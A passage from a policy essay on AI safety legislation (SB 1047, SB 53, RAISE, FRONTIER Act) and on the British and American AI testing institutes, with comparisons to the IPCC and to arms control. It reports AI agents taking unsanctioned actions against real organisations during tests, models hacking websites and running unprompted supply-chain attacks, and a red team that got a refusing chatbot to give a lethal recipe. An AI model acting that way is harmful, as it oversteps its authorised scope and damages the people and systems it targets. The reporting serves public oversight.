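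### From SB 1047 to New York's RAISE Act

Several state legislators got further with AI bills than Congress did, and the same people and text appear in successive bills. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups that "sponsor" a bill help write and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode, a youth organization, and the lobbying arms of the Center for AI Safety and the Economic Security Project. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

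Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a study of frontier AI. Their final report, released in June 2025, favored publishing safety information, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A month later, Wiener expanded SB 53, a smaller bill he had already introduced, to fit the report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

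SB 53 picks out models by the amount of computing used to train them, much as SB 1047 did. The bills differ most in what they require of companies.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, final version 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan for severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
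| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Yes | No | No |

Wiener also kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. SB 53 legally required large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had promised at the Seoul summit, so they had less to oppose.

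Encode and the Economic Security Project's California arm sponsored both bills. The second bill had a new third sponsor, the Secure AI Project. One of its founders, Nick Beckstead, had run the FTX Future Fund, and another, Thomas Woodside, had worked at the Center for AI Safety and been a Horizon fellow at Georgetown's CSET. Wiener fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur well, but he depended on nonprofits to keep specialists employed between the two bills, and much of the money in their field came from a few donors.

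In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat with a computer science degree who had worked at the data company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after Bores and Gounardes agreed to replace much of it with text based on California's SB 53. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which was in California's earlier bill, SB 1047, but not in SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027.

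In his 2024 essay on the policy window, Leicht was partly right that the fight over SB 1047 had mainly organized the opposition. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI executives and investors, spent more than $8 million to defeat him, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. But SB 1047 also left behind sponsors and tested language, and two governors signed weaker versions within 15 months of its veto.

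### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious federal AI bill came from two members who needed less help from staff than most. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was a congressman's chief of staff before she was elected to Congress. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they released a 269-page draft in June 2026 and split it into separate bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

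The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, on July 23. Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. These duties would grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

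The FRONTIER Act brought back, by another route, the outside audit that Wiener had dropped in California. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, had promoted a system in which the government licenses competing private verifiers and can revoke their licenses if their work fails. It backed a 2025 California bill along these lines, which stalled. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal version so far, but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent.

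The FRONTIER Act would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. By November Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues report, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If Congress does not pass the bill by January, it lapses and has to start again. Trahan's staff will have the text ready, but Democrats could lose Obernolte, the Republican who did most to write it.

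### A caucus and a possible select committee

On November 19, 2026, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. After a serious AI incident, it plans to bring together developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and their staff and identify possible responses. It will also keep congressional offices informed and raise public awareness, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

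In September, ten House members pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own model had broken into Hugging Face (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Six of the ten later joined the caucus. A quick briefing on such an incident would be useful, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so developers will decide how much to tell it. Whether the caucus retains what it learns will depend on aides in the offices of its three leaders. The incident reports that the FRONTIER Act would require could give those aides more reliable information.

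Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, or eight of 29 with the three leaders included. Democratic members Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters signed a letter in August 2024 asking Newsom to veto California's SB 1047, so joining the caucus does not mean they will support every AI safety bill.

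Ben Ray Luján, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, argued in a letter of September 24 that caucuses and task forces have helped lawmakers learn about AI but cannot replace a standing institution that develops expertise and carries out sustained oversight. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted the select committee to coordinate the existing committees. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a similar request two weeks earlier. Luján's office had experience with temporary help, because a TechCongress fellow had worked on AI there in 2025.

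A select committee on AI would have its own staff, but the incoming House chairs who oppose one would have to share with it a subject that now brings publicity and donations. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

### What the November elections changed

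Democrats won at least 259 House seats in November 2026, 44 more than in 2024, so at least 44 new members have to set up offices. Each office can have up to 18 permanent jobs, or almost 800 in total. Experienced aides can fill some of these jobs, but aides to defeated Republicans will find few openings with Democrats.

The change on committees is larger, and expertise on the losing party's staff is hard to keep. By custom the House majority gets about two-thirds of a committee's staff money, so the Republican share will fall by about half in January. Democrats will have roughly twice as many positions to fill. Three of the 14 fellows in TechCongress's 2025 placements worked for the Republican staff of House committees, on subjects including AI and chip exports.

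Some experienced members gain power. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, Lofgren, who has served in the House for 31 years, is due to lead the Science Committee and has named AI as one of her priorities. She expects it to be harder to legislate on than quantum computing or fusion. She also sits on the five-member AI commission that House Democrats set up in December 2025, and four of its members joined the caucus. House Democrats therefore start with several members who know the subject, but the commission's critics say those members have taken too much campaign money from AI investors and executives.

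### Following staff careers

The retention figures from TechCongress and Horizon cannot show how much the fellowships achieved, because people who apply for a policy fellowship might have gone into government anyway. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, dealt with this problem for four other American public service fellowships by comparing fellows with finalists who did not get a place. They used public career profiles to track how each group's employment changed after the program, covering 2,141 people in 17 cohorts.

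In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank but was still significant eight years after the program began. Yet 57 percent of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards. A fellowship program could therefore truthfully report that most of its alumni entered government, even if many would have done so without it.

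None of the four programs worked with Congress, so a researcher would have to repeat the comparison for AAAS, TechCongress and Horizon. The House and Senate regularly publish payroll records that name their staff, which would show who stayed on as staff. Fellows with outside salaries do not appear in those records, so those three organizations would have to supply lists of their fellows and finalists.

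The study should also record what people worked on. A former fellow who moves to farm policy in Congress is still in public service but no longer works on AI risk. The most useful figure would be the number of aides who handled AI in 2023 and still handle it in 2027, broken down by party and by whether they were fellows. Comparing fellows whose employers narrowly lost in November with those whose employers narrowly won could show how much AI expertise an election alone removes. If the next AI bill reuses old text, interviews with the drafters could show whether they found it in a file, got it from an outside group or remembered it.

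## Whether government AI institutes can sustain the issue: Britain and the United States

Until 2023, private donors paid for most of the independent work on AI risk. In November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a team of government specialists to test the most advanced models. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Both have a weak legal position, since no law requires them to exist and companies do not have to let them test anything. In most other ways they have diverged widely.

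| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the science and technology department, with no statute of its own | Part of a Commerce Department agency, with no statute of its own |
| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than three times the American number | Small, with several recent departures |
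| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Publications since June 2026 | Tests of American and Chinese models, research, and a report on an incident in its own testing | Assessments of Chinese models, and guidance on handling incidents |
| Leadership | Interim director appointed in September 2025 | No permanent director |

Figures from two articles imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on its AI institute. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, put the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from that summer, put the British budget at almost six times the American. It counted $15 million for the American center, which was also getting half of a $10 million loan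 from a federal technology fund that year. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the nonprofit work on AI safety, but its budget figures match the Associated Press'.

### British tests in the news

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce with £100 million in funding. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). By May 2024, according to AISI, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had released Inspect, a free program for testing models. It was also opening an office in San Francisco, where it hoped to hire more people and work closely with the American institute.

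Labour won the general election two months later. Lewis's findings on American agencies suggest that a change of government is a serious test for a body less than a year old. Labour kept the institute but later changed its name and remit.

The institute's work has often reached the news. In April 2026 it published an evaluation showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quoted the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it. A month later, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described how the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems, got a chatbot to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home. The chatbot refused at first, but gave a list of equipment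 and a step-by-step recipe after the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being told to. These attacks compromise a target through software it relies on. The model carried them out more often than OpenAI's earlier models did, according to AISI.

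AISI has also reported that during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Michels would have expected officials to keep quiet about something so embarrassing to their organization. Disclosing the incident counts in the institute's favor, though the people affected might have made it public anyway.

These stories show that a standing body can give reporters specific, alarming facts about AI several times a year, but not how much the institute adds to public attention. Mythos and Astra were already among the most closely watched AI models, so newspapers would have written about their dangers without a government test. As with the AI summits, nobody seems to have counted the coverage. A researcher could start by counting coverage of the institute's lower-profile publications, such as AISI's November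 2026 study of how evaluations of AI monitoring systems can mislead. If newspapers ignored those, the institute would be getting attention mainly from companies' model releases.

### The extra £120 million

The government announced another £120 million for the institute on October 24, 2026, four days before the budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the money would pay for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, but did not say how many years it would cover. The institute's current budget is roughly £60–70 million a year, so spending the new money over three years would raise it by about 60 percent.

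AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to the year's security incidents. In September, it became public that an OpenAI model in training had hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use.

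The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products the government also tests, will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits go to the laboratory, not the institute, but a minister who depends on them may be less keen to see a critical report published.

Nothing in British law would prevent a minister from closing the institute. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make the companies' testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an independent public body. By September 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill. A statute may matter less in Britain than in the United States, because a British government with a large majority can repeal a law fairly easily. A public body can also last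 without one, as the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has since 1989. Still, ministers would have to defend a repeal in Parliament, whereas without a statute they could close the institute simply by announcing it.

### Created from leftover money

The Biden administration based the American institute on an executive order and on promises it obtained in 2023 from the leading AI developers to let the government test new models before release. Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he writes that Congress had neither authorized nor funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of "couch change" left in its budget. He was about the fifth person hired, and Stanford paid his salary, an arrangement similar to a congressional fellowship.

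Reich did not think the companies had been hard to persuade. Government testing let them claim that they were not the only judges of their own models, and it might protect them if a model later caused a disaster. He often worried that people would treat the institute's tests as a safety certificate, although the tests covered only a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is close to Edelman's point about reassurance, since people who hear that the government tested a model may relax more than the test justifies.

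According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), top AI companies also asked Congress in a July 2024 letter to give the institute a legal basis. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed another letter that October, asking Congress to act before the end of the year, but it did not. Companies rarely lobby for a body that could hurt them, so their support suggests that they did not expect the institute to restrict them much. But they may also have preferred one competent federal tester to fifty states with their own rules.

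After President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, Reich hoped the institute would survive because it concentrated on national security, which mattered to both administrations. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, and kept testing models. Lewis would therefore not have counted this as an ending, while Peters and Hogwood would probably have called it a succession.

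In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and the administration was feuding with the company. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him but then resigned, which MeriTalk called the second leadership change in three months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director.

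The center gained access to more models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the White House told the center to remove its announcement of these agreements from its website.

### When the American center stopped publishing

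The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The order to stop had come about two months before that.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The following week, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the order took effect. The center continued to test models internally. Transformer also dates the halt in publication to June.

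The halt was shorter and narrower than the November account suggests. In early June the newest item on NIST's list of the center's publications was an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. By November 24, NIST had added four more. The first, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on July 17, about six weeks after Trump signed the order. It found the Chinese model roughly as capable as one OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and less likely than American models to refuse sensitive questions about biology. The others were an assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, done jointly with the British institute; an assessment of GLM-5.3; and a set of practices for preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, the kind of accident that had alarmed people that summer.

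All three models the center assessed were Chinese. NIST's list includes only two full tests of American models, which the center carried out with the British institute in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The center has since published work on American companies' security. The June order therefore interrupted a series that already left out most of the models Americans use. The US government's public testing of those models seems to have ended around the time of the change of president.

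This is also the most serious gap, because in 2026 American models attacked real organizations during tests. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its models Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered but none that the American center had. The center may have found some and reported them privately. In 2025 both companies described their work with the institute and the center, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

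Some secrecy can be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same, and security officials are used to classifying such details. But the British institute tests many of the same models and publishes summaries without giving away the method. In the United States, even the rules for testing are hard to obtain. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary framework, despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

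### Closer to the president

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, Reuters reported, citing The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, so the White House was gaining control of it before the June order. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

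Critics fear that political appointees will change or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that decisions this important need a public explanation and are not getting one.

Others argue that being closer to Trump could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official also said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. Events that summer support this argument. The government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most powerful models and influenced the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the center had tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its results seem to have made little difference. The president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary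 and a few businessmen mattered more. The center is several levels down in the Commerce Department, so even its excellent work may go unread by the people making these decisions.

Britain's experience suggests that an institute can have influence with the country's leader and still publish openly. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, and it works with the government's cybersecurity center, yet it publishes regularly. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was most useful when its leaders could take their case to the president.

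But the White House is a risky place to keep expertise. The pandemic preparedness office there lost all its remaining staff within six months of Trump's return. If the three officials move and the next president dismisses them, the center will have lost its most experienced people too. The arrangement would be safer if the center kept its own director and the right to publish, and sent somebody to White House meetings.

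### The House bill

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026 but still had not written it into law. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment is still authorized by law but has no funding.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also led work on the FRONTIER Act. The bill would establish the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because he did not yet know how much the center needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House procedural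 rule that prevented the committee from authorizing more than the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew it too. The bill would order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some members would put it in a department with more national security experience, such as Energy or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote business.

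Obernolte and Lori Trahan's larger draft package would give the center $100 million and require it to license the private auditors that AI companies would have to hire. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti gave the figure as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In November, according to the paper, Obernolte said House Republicans hoped to pass their AI legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. A bipartisan group of senators has also been trying to establish the center in law.

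A statute would probably help, judging by the agencies Lewis studied, but less than its supporters hope. Congress could authorize $20 million and then not appropriate it, and a law that merely says the center exists would not have prevented the June order. Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each test by a fixed date, unless an official explains in writing why publication would be dangerous. The pandemic office missed a report that the law required, so the center might miss its deadlines too, but senators could at least point to the violation.

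On August 3, five Democratic senators called for something broader, a law setting out how the government evaluates AI models. One of their reasons was that customers who fear losing access to American models might buy Chinese ones. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their complaint about the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models.

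### The international network and the EU AI Office

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, launched an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They first met in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump's election. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods for testing models.

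The work is needed because testers do not agree on how to measure what AI agents do. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way. Shared methods would also make it harder for a government to dismiss another country's results.

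The network gives the American center a reason to keep working with other countries, and the Kimi K3 assessment came out of such work. But the network's founding statement only listed things members might do together, without setting specific goals. The network has no treaty and could not prevent a member from leaving, so it is much weaker than the UN climate conferences, whose members have a legal duty to meet.

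The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the only founding member with a law to enforce. Under the AI Act, companies that train the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. The office had to arrange a code of practice for these companies by May 2, 2025, and published it about two months late. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, from August 2026, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales.

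A company that loses patience with the British institute can stop sending it models, but it cannot withhold them from the EU's AI Office without leaving the European market or breaking the law. The EU's AI Act also protects trade secrets, so the office may learn more than the British institute but publish less of what it learns. The office has had the power to impose fines for only a few months, and there is not yet enough experience to judge whether legal powers help keep the public or politicians concerned.

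### More money in London, less openness in Washington

The American center helped publish tests of American models in late 2024, when interest in AI risk seems to have been weakening. In 2026, when AI was in the news almost every day, the White House stopped it from publishing for a while, and it issued nothing comparable on American models. This does not fit the view of sceptics, who expect standing bodies to decline when the public loses interest.

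The peak in attention was probably part of the cause. When few officials cared about AI testing, they had little reason to interfere with the center, a small office in the Commerce Department. Once models such as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the president's staff all wanted a say in who tested them and what the public was told. The sceptics are right that politics decided the outcome, but the center lost its freedom to publish because officials had become interested in its work. If their interest had declined, they might have left it alone.

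In Britain, rising attention brought more money. Sceptics can argue that ministers wanted something to announce, since the extra £120 million followed a year of incidents and came two days after many websites had gone offline. Defenders can reply that the institute was a sensible place to put the money because it already had researchers, testing software and agreements with the companies. Both accounts are probably true, and the October announcement isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

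A comparison between countries might show whether the institutes made a difference. Several governments had an AI institute before the incidents of 2026 and many did not, although they all read the same news. Researchers could compare how much each government then added to its AI testing budget, and how many months passed before the money produced a published test. The countries with institutes were more concerned to begin with, so the comparison would have to allow for earlier spending and public opinion. If, after that adjustment, the countries with institutes spent no more and moved no faster than the others, the sceptics' explanation would be enough.

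Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were most likely to close at about age five. Neither institute is that old yet, and the American center will reach that age in 2028 or 2029. The United States elects a president in November 2028, and Britain has to hold a general election by August 2029.

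## Whether narrowing is the price of survival: the evidence

Both government AI institutes got new names and mandates in 2025, and both still exist. Critics of institutions would credit the changes for this. They would say much the same about the IPCC, which lets governments edit its summaries, and about arms control experts, who stopped asking for disarmament. To test this claim, we need to know who dropped a topic, why, and whether anyone would have closed the body if it had refused.

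### What governments take out of climate reports

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line but accept the chapters underneath without such scrutiny, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). Approving a summary usually takes a week. Delegates comment on a sentence, and the authors defend it or suggest new wording. If a few delegates are still unhappy, they talk to the authors in a corridor. If many are, one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country chair a separate meeting that can go on for days.

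De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, based on her observations of IPCC plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, finds that most government comments make the text clearer, but that governments also delete passages they cannot agree on. In 2014, while negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, they objected to a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. The graph was cut, and only a vague sentence about the protocol remained. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that at a later session Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear.

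The authors have some power too. By convention nobody changes a statement without their consent, and when delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign and the delegates compromised. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the carbon budget, the idea that any limit on warming implies a limit on the total carbon dioxide people can ever emit. It won approval, but only after every other part of that year's summary. According to *Changing climate change*, the authors had heard rumors of the opposition and prepared their chapter to withstand it.

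In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Mach, Freeman and colleagues examined how the summaries change during review. According to Carnegie Science, where the team worked, revision usually made the summaries longer but could shorten passages on very sensitive political issues. Team member Chris Field called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* He had co-chaired an IPCC working group, so he was partly judging his own work.

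In these cases, except for the carbon budget, governments were arguing over which countries or industries were to blame, not trying to hide how dangerous warming could become. If the reports understate the danger, the scientists may be part of the reason.

### Scientists' own caution

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier IPCC projections with what happened. The 2001 assessment projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. The 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. It left out any acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models could not reproduce the changes scientists were already observing. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates of up to two meters.

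Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Outside pressure works in the same direction. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole did form in the unusually cold winter of 2010–11. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too calm.

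The evidence covers only a few measurements, and the IPCC has also erred in the other direction. Its first report projected more warming than followed. Alexis Berg of Harvard, replying on Science Feedback to a newspaper article that claimed scientists had badly underestimated climate change, said their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The IPCC also filled the gap on ice, though caution delayed this by fourteen years. Its 2021 summary, which governments approved line by line, warned that sea level rise approaching two meters by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

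### How often reports mention each level of warming

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, tested whether climate research concentrates on mild outcomes. They counted every mention of a temperature in the IPCC's fifth assessment and its special reports up to 2020, then compared the counts with published estimates of how likely each level of warming was at two concentrations of carbon dioxide. Stated policies would have led to the lower one, 550 parts per million, and many scenarios exceed the higher one, 700, by 2100. Today's level is above 420.

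| Warming above pre-industrial levels | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | about two-thirds | just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | less than 1% |

Over half of the mentions were of 1.5°C. The mismatch was smaller at 550 parts per million but remained. The true mismatch may be larger than the table shows, because many mentions of high temperatures were not about future warming. One volume mentioned 8°C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the temperature that suits salmon.

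In 2022 the team repeated the count on every IPCC report then available. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C about equally often. The share of mentions above 2°C began to fall in the fifth assessment and was 14 percent in the sixth.

Counting mentions of temperatures has a serious weakness. Much of the research on the effects of climate change uses a high-emissions scenario that leads to about 4.3°C by 2100, and a paper can discuss that scenario at length without stating the temperature. Later research has also made 6°C look less likely than it did in the estimates Jehn and colleagues used. The IPCC also assesses the scientific literature and does no research of its own, so a gap in its reports may come from a gap in the literature.

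Warming of 1.5°C gets so much attention mainly because governments at the 2015 Paris conference asked the IPCC for a special report on it, which came out in 2018. By Jehn's measure that report is the clearest sign of narrowing, but politically it was one of the boldest documents the IPCC has produced. It found that keeping warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030. The Trump administration approved the summary but put on record that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's climate conference the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report. An approved report can therefore go further than powerful governments want and still draw researchers away from the worst cases.

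The changes in the climate case therefore have several causes. Politics removed the passages about blame and produced the 2018 report on 1.5°C, scientific habits produced the cautious estimates, and new evidence justified part of the move away from very high temperatures. The IPCC would almost certainly have survived bolder sea-level estimates, since it survived the 2018 report. Giving up line-by-line approval, which De Pryck considers one of the main reasons policymakers trust the reports, would have been riskier. But approval did not keep the United States from withdrawing in 2026.

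### Arms control instead of disarmament

In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for general disarmament, and the next year each proposed a treaty to achieve it in stages. By the end of the decade they were negotiating only limits on particular weapons. Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973, thought this was a swindle. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) she argued that the superpowers were using arms control to regulate their arms race, and that partial agreements had replaced disarmament.

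Warhead counts support her on the 1970s. The SALT agreements of 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers, but a missile with three warheads counted the same as a missile with one. By the Pentagon's estimates, American long-range forces carried about 5,700 warheads in 1972 and more than 9,000 in 1979. Soviet forces went from about 2,500 to about 5,000. The total American stockpile, which also included short-range weapons, fell from about 26,500 to about 24,000 in those years, mainly because the military was retiring old weapons. No treaty required it to do so.

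Arms controllers have two good replies. First, they had promised only a smaller chance of war, not fewer weapons, and an arsenal can grow while the temptation to strike first shrinks. The ABM Treaty may also have prevented an even larger build-up, although nobody can know how many more warheads the two governments would have built without it. Second, the negotiators of the 1970s worked out how to define weapons and check compliance by satellite. Their successors used this work in the START treaty of 1991, which did require deep cuts. Those cuts came only after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, a change the arms controllers had not caused but were ready for.

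In this case the narrowing came from both the experts and politics, and new evidence played little part. Many of the experts preferred arms control from the start, and neither superpower had shown that it would disarm. The experts could not have kept their influence in Washington while demanding disarmament, but they could have worked elsewhere. The Stockholm institute that Myrdal helped to found continued to study disarmament with Swedish government funding, and it still exists. Modest aims also did not protect the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which lost money and senior staff in 1973 for supposedly conceding too much in negotiating limits that Myrdal considered worthless.

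### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. Vice President Vance accused European governments of suppressing free speech there the same day.

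In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would study serious risks to security, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". But he also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. The Fortune journalist Meyer (2025) reported that the institute had originally worked on weapons and on humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI, and partly on misinformation and bias.

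The table compares this earlier remit with the institute's later work.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
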